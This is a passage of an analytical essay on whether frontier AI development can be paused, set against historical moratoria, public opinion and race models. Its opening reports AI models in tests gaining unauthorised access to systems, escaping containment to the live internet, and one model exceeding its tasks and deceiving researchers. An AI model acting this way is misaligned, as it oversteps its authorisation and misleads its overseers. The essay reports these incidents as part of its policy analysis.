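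Separately, on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. The company's own Preparedness Framework then required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach the critical level, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. The large training run had restarted on 28 August, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists only some smaller experimental runs as still on hold.

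On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described pausing external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, internal ones. For several weeks it also halted the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments in which its models practise tasks. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, though some environments still awaited manual review or better monitoring. In April the company had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them.

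OpenAI and Anthropic did not pause together. In mid-August, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold, Anthropic's position was that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

OpenAI stopped training again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, it set AI agents to try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to OpenAI's statement in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access.

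OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reported weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

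OpenAI also dropped a planned release. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, but in internal tests it went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". On 17 November, less than two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026).

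On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's next delay, which did not follow an incident. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November until at least January. The two main reasons he gave, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), were to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

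At the same time, Anthropic adopted a rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure on the company from investors and rivals.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, published on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. The article still concludes that Anthropic delayed something, because by its account the company had disclosed the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, which may make later claims easier to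 check.

A manager can stop a company's training run simply by ordering it, but having a reason to give the order is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic had strong reasons of their own, since a company whose agents break into other people's systems risks its customers' trust, and stolen weights are a commercial loss. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field, which it says requires government and industry to coordinate in a way that others can verify. The pauses of 2026 are evidence about pacing within a company, but they are little evidence of whether a company would stop for long if outsiders bore the risk and its rivals carried on.

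Amodei does not regard them as a first step towards a general halt either. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### Conditions that made stopping easier

Five conditions recur in these cases, though no case clearly meets all of them. The entries below are rough judgements.

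| Case | Few laboratories | One main funder | Little military value | Short stop | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Yes, in the US | No | Seven months | Weakened bacteria |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | Yes | Largely | Uncertain | One year | Partial |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Three years | Partial |
| Heritable editing | No | No | Yes | No fixed end | Embryo screening |
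| Mirror bacteria | Yes | No | Uncertain | No fixed end | Mirror molecules |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Days to weeks | Partial |

Frontier AI is still the work of a few companies, so a handful of executives could agree to stop, as the influenza researchers did. But each would know how quickly the others could catch up. Amodei estimates that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

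No official can halt the work by refusing a grant, because investors fund it. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Ortutay, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. People who invest such sums expect new models. Cohen supplied his ring of DNA on conditions, and the nearest equivalent here is the advanced chip, which only a few companies make and governments can control.

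Military value is an even greater obstacle. OpenAI's definition of a critical cyber capability includes finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and developing ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Intelligence agencies would want such a tool and would worry about a rival being the only one to have it.

The AI companies kept their stops short, which may not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If he is right, a company can repair its security during a pause of a few weeks but cannot solve the main problem. If Amodei is right that developers can build AI safely while moving more slowly, a series of short delays might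 achieve much of what is needed.

Weakened bacteria did the most to end the DNA moratorium peacefully, because they gave most researchers a safer way to do the experiments they had wanted to do. AI developers can use isolated computers and close monitoring in a similar way. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers, which is a bearable increase. But these measures are less dependable than weakened bacteria, because AI agents can search for ways out of containment, and OpenAI's agents found several when told to look.

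### How much did people want to do the research?

The successful cases may make suspensions look easier than they are. Research that few people want to do is the easiest to stop, so a long and well-kept suspension may reflect weak demand more than a strong norm. Mirror bacteria are the clearest example of weak demand. Heritable editing has more supporters, but few patients need it because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead.

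The DNA moratorium does not fit that explanation. Molecular biologists badly wanted to use the new method, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. But the moratorium lasted seven months and ended with most of the work permitted. The American funding pause of 2014 comes closer to a long stop on research that scientists were eager to do, and it held back eleven projects after the exemptions. None of these cases involved researchers giving up, for years, a technology that investors, customers and armed forces all wanted.

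Violations of a suspension and failed calls for one are also easy to miss. The world learned of He's experiment because journalists found the records of his clinical trial and he wanted credit for the work. If a more discreet researcher had done it, the norm might have appeared intact. Calls for a suspension that nobody heeded tend to be left out of lists of precedents. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced that it would comply.

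## How public pressure acts on governments

The people who signed the 2023 letter had also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one. No government did. Campaigners who want an international suspension usually have to get through five steps, and can fail at any of them:

1. **Opinion.** Enough people have to be worried. Their worry may be shallow, or about something other than the danger the campaigners have in mind.
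2. **Campaign.** Somebody has to turn the worry into a demand that a government could carry out.
3. **Local or legislative action.** Councils, voters or legislators have to adopt the demand. They may lack authority over the research, or pass something symbolic.
4. **Negotiating position.** The national government has to take the demand to its rivals. It may instead make a smaller concession that calms the public.
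5. **Treaty.** The rivals have to agree, and the legislature has to ratify the result.

### The partial test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The bomb was far more powerful than its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Within weeks of the explosion, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing.

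Fallout from nuclear tests contaminated people's food. Strontium-90 in the fallout behaves like calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and then into children's bones and teeth. Researchers in St Louis began collecting baby teeth in 1958 and found more strontium-90 in them as testing increased. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In November 1961, women in dozens of American cities held a one-day strike against the arms race.

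The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated, without signing an agreement. The halt lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961 with a long series of tests, including the largest explosion ever made.

The negotiators wanted to ban every kind of nuclear test. Other countries can detect a test in the open air by collecting debris that drifts beyond the tester's borders, but an underground test can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders thought the inspections would be used for spying. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept at most three inspections a year, and the Americans had reduced their demand to seven.

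Democratic pressure worked both for and against a nuclear test ban. Many voters wanted an end to fallout, but President Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate, where a comprehensive ban with few inspections would probably have failed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union avoided this problem by leaving out underground tests. In July 1963 they agreed in less than two weeks to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after Kennedy promised the military a vigorous programme of underground testing.

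The United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not sign, and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Even so, fallout declined sharply, which was what most of the public had asked for. Many people then lost interest, and the campaign shrank while the arms race continued.

Historians disagree about how much the protesters mattered. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, gives them much of the credit for the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Marc Trachtenberg sees the treaty mainly as part of a settlement over Germany, because it helped keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. Protest explains well why governments dealt with fallout first, but it explains less well why they agreed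 when they did, since the campaign had already been strong for years.

### The Freeze

In 1980 the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She kept the proposal simple so that people without technical knowledge could support it. It was also mutual and verifiable, which answered the charge that she wanted America to disarm alone.

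The Freeze campaign got through the first three steps faster than almost any movement before it. Roughly a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That autumn, ten states held referendums on the proposal and nine approved it. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution that amendments had weakened. The Senate rejected a freeze in October.

The campaign failed at the fourth step. President Reagan refused to propose a freeze because he thought it would lock in Soviet advantages. Polls put support for a freeze at around 70 per cent, but millions of its supporters evidently voted for Reagan in 1984, when he won 49 of the 50 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed a freeze.

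Historians who credit the movement look instead at what Reagan did. Jeffrey Knopf argues that protest pushed a reluctant administration into arms talks earlier than it would otherwise have entered them. Wittner and David Cortright also see the movement's influence in Reagan's softer language about nuclear war and in Congress's refusal to pay for all the missiles he wanted. In November 1981, under pressure from huge protests in Europe against new American missiles, Reagan offered to cancel them if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Several of his officials expected Moscow to refuse, but in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty on much the same terms.

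Others give the main credit to the leaders. Paul Lettow argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the marches. Beth Fischer dates his change of approach to late 1983 and links it to his alarm at how close the two countries might have come to war. Reagan's supporters add that the treaty followed the missile deployment that the protesters had tried to prevent. The evidence supports the modest claim that the movement made refusing to negotiate politically damaging. It had little control over the terms, and the negotiators never agreed on a freeze.

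### Cambridge and the ETC Group

A city can sometimes stop research without waiting for a national government. In the summer of 1976, Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments that needed moderately strict containment. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings at which scientists from Harvard and MIT argued on both sides. The city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended it by three months.

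Cambridge used the time to appoint a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, who questioned scientists on both sides for months. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the work proceed under the federal rules with some extra precautions, and the city council wrote this into law in February. Biotechnology companies later settled in the city, partly because its rules were clear.

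The moratorium succeeded because the council had authority over the buildings, wanted an answer it could get in six months, and did not need anyone else to join. The council could not stop the same experiment in another city, the weakness Drexler saw in local bans.

ETC's campaign for a nanotechnology moratorium, which reached its height in 2003, failed at an early stage. It attracted press coverage, and Prince Charles asked the Royal Society to look into the risks. But in a survey of British adults for the Society's inquiry, only 29 per cent had heard of nanotechnology. Most people therefore could not have pressed the government to stop it, and the campaign had no evidence of harm comparable to the strontium found in milk after nuclear tests. In 2004 the inquiry rejected a moratorium, though it recommended treating manufactured nanoparticles as new chemicals and keeping them out of the environment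 as far as possible. The US Congress had already authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years in December 2003.

### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

The public is already familiar with AI. Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults whether AI technology in the country was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent chose "too quickly" and 8 per cent "too slowly", with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Among Democrats, 76 per cent chose "too quickly", as did 54 per cent of Republicans.

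Other pollsters get similar answers. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, with another 16 per cent unsure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in early May. Fox News asked registered voters about the *use* of AI, and 6 in 10 thought it was moving too quickly. The lowest of these figures, half of voters, comes from a September poll reported by Gold (2026) in *The public wants a say in AI development*.

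In July 2023, 72 per cent of 1,001 people polled preferred to slow AI development and 8 per cent preferred to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the poll, favours caution. Its question also differed from those in later polls, so the figures do not show a trend. They do show that a large majority already wanted slower development more than three years ago, but the companies sped up anyway. The public has lacked a way to turn that opinion into policy.

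People who say AI is developing "too fast" can also mean different things. A Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll worried most about self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A law protecting drivers might satisfy him, but a suspension of frontier training would not affect the trucks that existing AI can already drive.

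Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the firm's survey of 2,000 adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, published the results. Just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. For "superhuman" AI, 64 per cent wanted either no development at all or none until someone had confirmed that people could control it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

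Respondents in the 2025 survey first read a description of the technology, including that many researchers expected AI to go from expert level to superhuman very quickly, perhaps within weeks. This may have made a pause more attractive. Respondents also rated each policy separately. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third supported both that and an immediate pause. Many of them may have been expressing support for caution in any form.

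### What would people give up?

People who were asked about the pace of AI could say it was moving too fast without having to choose between a slower pace and, say, an earlier cancer treatment. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83 per cent called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 60 per cent said the same of competing with other countries.

The public cares about competing with China, but less than the White House does. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important goal for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. In a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans, reported in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over being first. Half of respondents wanted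 the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and tests. Daniel Colson, whose AI Policy Institute ran the poll, still concluded that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option".

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, only 1 per cent of voters named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option, according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But 56 per cent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Both figures can be right, since a voter may consider many factors major but decide on only one or two. A politician who ignores the issue therefore takes some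 risk, though less than one who ignores prices.

The industry has also spent money to make opposing it riskier. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing in August 2025. The results were mixed. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely withdrew from contested general-election races. Supporters of stricter rules also had wealthy donors.

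### Votes against data centres

People have been more willing to make sacrifices when the issue is local. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, as well as milder restrictions. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Three more measures, in Arkansas and North Dakota, were due for a vote in December.

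Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in the webinar Mills covered that Democratic and Republican areas had voted in much the same way. In Sunbury, Ohio, 79 per cent of voters approved a ban on large facilities. These voters were turning down investment, jobs and tax revenue, so their votes show more commitment than answers to a poll would.

Ohioans voting on data center measures talked about electricity bills, water, noise and secretive officials, Isabel Nissley reported in WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Few were voting about superintelligence. A company could meet most of their objections by paying for its own power station and moving further from houses, and it would still train the same models.

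The restrictions are also a poor substitute for a suspension. Many apply only to sites above 25 megawatts or last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). A 25-megawatt cap would exclude anything like the gigawatt complex at New Carlisle, but only from the town that adopted it. The cap would also treat a site that trains frontier models the same as one that stores films. Limits on new sites may even help the largest AI companies, because data centres that already have permits and power become more valuable.

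The effect would be larger if enough places refused data centres. Campaigners in Ohio, which has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, are collecting signatures to prohibit large data centres in the state constitution. Investors seem to take the politics seriously. Nvidia's shares fell 9.3 per cent two days after the election, and NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) attributed the wider fall in AI shares to fears of a slower build-out. A banker quoted there still expected sites already under construction to keep model upgrades on track through 2028. Local opposition could therefore limit computing capacity, but only several years from now, and the companies' own timetables are measured in months.

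In June 2026, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until lawmakers passed protections against AI's dangers. The bill was still in committee after the November election. The Democrats won that election decisively, but President Trump can veto whatever they pass, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers.

### Letters from scientists and a White House accord

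In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

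The statement uses the word "prohibition", but it sets conditions for lifting the ban, which makes it a suspension. Such a varied group could sign it easily because it left out what governments would have to agree on: who would decide that a consensus existed, how anyone would check compliance, and what would happen if China refused.

Later appeals asked for less. As its title suggests, the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" was about the speed of development, not a prohibition. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave an essay nearly the same title that September. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under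 independent oversight, as CNA reported in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

A government could act on the October letter without giving up any research, so the letter is easier to accept than a suspension but much weaker. It still met resistance. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that existing EU law was enough to deal with rogue AI. The prominent researcher Yann LeCun did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures.

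On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no formal enforcement mechanism. The signatories of the October letter objected that voluntary commitments were not enough.

Trump has refused to go further, arguing that China would gain an advantage. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he has said repeatedly. His administration has eased federal permits for data centres. It has agreed to talk with Beijing about AI but has not made a suspension its aim. Its one clear concession to outside scrutiny in October was small. It stopped blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for testing.

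Like Kennedy's move to underground testing, the accord gives a worried public something while the main activity continues. But the test ban ended most of the fallout, and anyone with a Geiger counter could confirm it. The accord's effect on danger will be much harder to see. If the companies have no further public incidents, voters may conclude that it worked. Another incident like the break-in at Hugging Face could make the accord look inadequate and renew demands that the government go further.

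### Governments that do not answer to voters

This pressure acts on governments that can lose elections. Drexler feared that a popular movement would stop research only in the democracies, and the history of the nuclear Freeze campaign gives his fear some support. In June 1982, the month of the New York march, a few Muscovites formed an independent peace group. Soviet authorities praised the marches in the West, but they harassed and arrested the group's members and put one of its founders in a psychiatric hospital.

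Public pressure on only one side can also delay an agreement. Soviet negotiators had some reason to hope that protesters would stop the American missiles in Europe without any Soviet concession. The missiles arrived anyway in November 1983, and the Soviets walked out of the talks and did not return to negotiations until 1985. A Chinese government that expected American voters to halt AI development would have a similar reason to wait.

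Autocrats can agree to limit a weapon without pressure from voters. Khrushchev faced no protest marches, but he signed the 1963 test ban, partly because of the cost of the arms race and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, warned him privately against resuming tests in 1961. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of colleagues and went ahead with the tests. The next year Sakharov urged a ban that exempted underground tests, and a minister promised to pass the idea on. An expert with access to the leader can partly substitute for a public campaign, but the leader can ignore him without political consequences.

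China's rulers have their own reasons to worry about uncontrollable AI, since they tightly control what their citizens read and how they organise. In 2023 Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control. In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China gave up very little by making these statements, and a government that fears losing control of its citizens may want more powerful AI to watch them.

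China's willingness to stop depends on what its leaders believe. If they expect superintelligence to escape everyone's control, including theirs, they have a reason to stop that does not depend on public opinion. If they think their engineers can keep it under control, American protests will not persuade them otherwise. Evidence might persuade them, particularly if it came from Chinese scientists they trust, but they would still want to know whether the Americans had really stopped.

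## Does restraint hand the lead to others?

American officials have the same doubt about China. If the United States stopped and China carried on, the argument goes, the pause would stop only the careful developers, and those least worried about the danger would still build the technology. The United States would also lose its influence over the technology and its chance to prepare defences first. Drexler made a similar argument in 1986, and it is still a common objection to suspending AI research.

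The objection combines three claims:

1. Rivals would continue if the leader stopped.
2. They could catch up before the leader started again.
3. Their lead would be worse than a race.

The argument that restraint hands the lead to others fails if any of its assumptions is false. A leader that stops keeps its lead if its rivals stop too. If they continue but would need two years to catch up, the leader can stop for one year and still be ahead. And if a race is more likely to end in catastrophe than a rival's victory is, losing the lead may be less bad than racing to keep it.

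### Would rivals continue?

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defence. Joy later praised this example, but the Soviet Union had secretly expanded its own programme instead of following it.

Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme and moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon when he said the United States was ending its own programme. They assumed the Americans had hidden their work better. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later reported that US intelligence had fed Moscow false hints of a secret programme. If he was right, the United States undermined its own example of restraint.

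The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program after the United States gave up its own, but this did not give Moscow a decisive advantage. Nixon's advisers had thought such weapons unreliable on the battlefield, and American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, so the United States had given up something it did not much need. The case shows that a rival may continue in secret, but it does not show what happens when the weapon is militarily important.

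The hydrogen bomb was a much more important case. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials had to decide whether to rush to build this far more powerful weapon. That October, a committee of scientific advisers chaired by Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised against it. Six members wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not developing the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to make the same pledge. Fermi and Rabi thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test without inspectors, and that its atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against a country that broke the pledge.

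President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, largely because the Soviet Union could build one too. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb nine months later and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

Sakharov concluded in his memoirs (1990) that American restraint would have changed nothing, because Stalin would have taken it for a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on either way. His view deserves weight, since he had joined the Soviet work in 1948, before Truman's decision. But he was then a young physicist with no part in Stalin's decisions, and he was judging an American halt rather than the mutual pledge that Fermi and Rabi had in mind. Stalin also died in March 1953, before either Soviet test.

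Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb even if the Soviet Union had not. American atomic bombs would have protected the country while it caught up.

Sometimes the rival is hardly racing. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared Germany would get one first. By 1942 the German army had concluded that it could not build a bomb in time to affect the war. Allied investigators found this out in late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but almost everyone else stayed.

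This history gives a leading country good reason to expect rivals to continue when they cannot check that it has stopped. But rivals do sometimes reciprocate. The Soviet Union kept to the nuclear testing halt of 1958 for almost three years, at a time when both sides could detect large tests.

### Could they catch up?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how long a leader could stop research before a follower caught up. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for copying the leader's methods. Copying slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy, so a leader that stops research stays ahead for longer than you would expect from the size of its lead.

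If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, its catch-up time is:

T\* = ln(1 + u) / δ

- T\* is the number of months the follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped.
- δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by copying.
- u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. It equals δG/a, where G is the gap in capability and a is the speed of the follower's own research.
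- ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the gap is 100 points. Each month the follower closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap by copying and gains another 3.4 points from its own research. It initially advances 16.7 points a month, so at that pace it is six months behind. Here u is 13.3 divided by 3.4, or about 3.9, and the formula gives ln(4.9)/0.133, or about 12 months, to close the gap. Halfway through that year, 31 points of the gap remain and the follower's pace has fallen to about 7.5 points a month. By the end of the year its pace has fallen to the 3.4 points a month that come from its own research.

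The doubling depends on how much the follower copies. In Gan's fuller version of the model, where research speeds up as AI improves, copying supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. If it supplied 41 per cent, a follower six months behind would catch up in 7.6 months. A follower that copied nothing would need 6.0 months, or 4.4 if it also had as much compute as the leader.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. The follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in the example is 3.4 points a month, about a fifth of the leader's former pace. If the leader goes slower than that, the follower eventually passes it, unless the leader finishes first. Even at a faster pace, the lead can shrink, leaving less time for a later stop. In the fuller model, a leader at full speed spends half its compute on capability research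 and could cut that share to about 0.86 per cent without losing the lead. If the leader cut it to 0.5 per cent and spent a quarter of its compute on safety, the follower could pass it after about 20 months.

A leader that falls behind can still win. In one of Gan's cases, the leader stops for 36 months while the follower carries on and passes it. But the leader finishes first, in month 39.6, because it restarts with far more compute than the follower, which no longer has anyone to copy. A one-day lag would be fatal, as Drexler feared, only if a rival used its brief lead to do something irreversible.

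Gan also calculates the probability of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. He covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. His main results assume that the first country to reach the second level then ends the danger from both countries, perhaps through some defensive intervention. He also calculates the risk if the other country continues until it reaches that level too.

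| What the two countries do | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both carry on to the finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and does no safety research | 71% | 96% |
| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27% | – |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

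If the winner of the race can end the danger, the leader gains almost as much from pausing alone for a year as from a mutual pause of the same length, though a mutual pause can last longer. This holds only if the leader spends the year on safety research. If it gives all its compute to customers instead, most of the benefit disappears and the follower overtakes it. Pausing alone also barely helps if the winner cannot make the loser's AI safe, so the result depends on something like Drexler's active shields.

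Some milder forms of restraint increase the risk. One rule Gan tests requires researchers to build each new model using one that is already some months old. Anthropic's new 14-day wait is a much shorter version. When a follower is racing the leader, the rule raises the risk from 80 to 87 per cent, because it slows the leader near the end, when the follower can catch up and build an equally dangerous system. A government worried about ceding the lead could fairly cite this result.

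It should not rely on the percentages, however. Gan took three figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: the six-month lead, the 12-month catch-up time and a 75 per cent risk from the leader's own AI if developed at full speed. He assumed that a six-month lead would last a year, then worked out how much copying that would take.

Estimates of the actual gap are close to his assumption. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Amodei similarly estimates that the lead rarely exceeds 6 to 12 months. These comparisons depend heavily on published models, and American companies have held back some of their best ones, so the true gap may be wider.

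The gap in chips is larger. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A country with much less compute would have to copy a lot to stay seven months behind, which makes Gan's assumption plausible. If his doubling holds, the United States could stop for about 14 months before China caught up, or closer to seven if Chinese developers rely mostly on their own research. Either would be long enough for the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried, but not for the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary.

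### Would their lead be worse than a race?

Racing makes the technology more dangerous because caution takes time. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70 per cent chance of causing one.

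The teams' choices depend on their enmity, *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. If two teams know each other's skill and one is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, its rival would find it worthwhile to lower its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead would raise that to 0.6.

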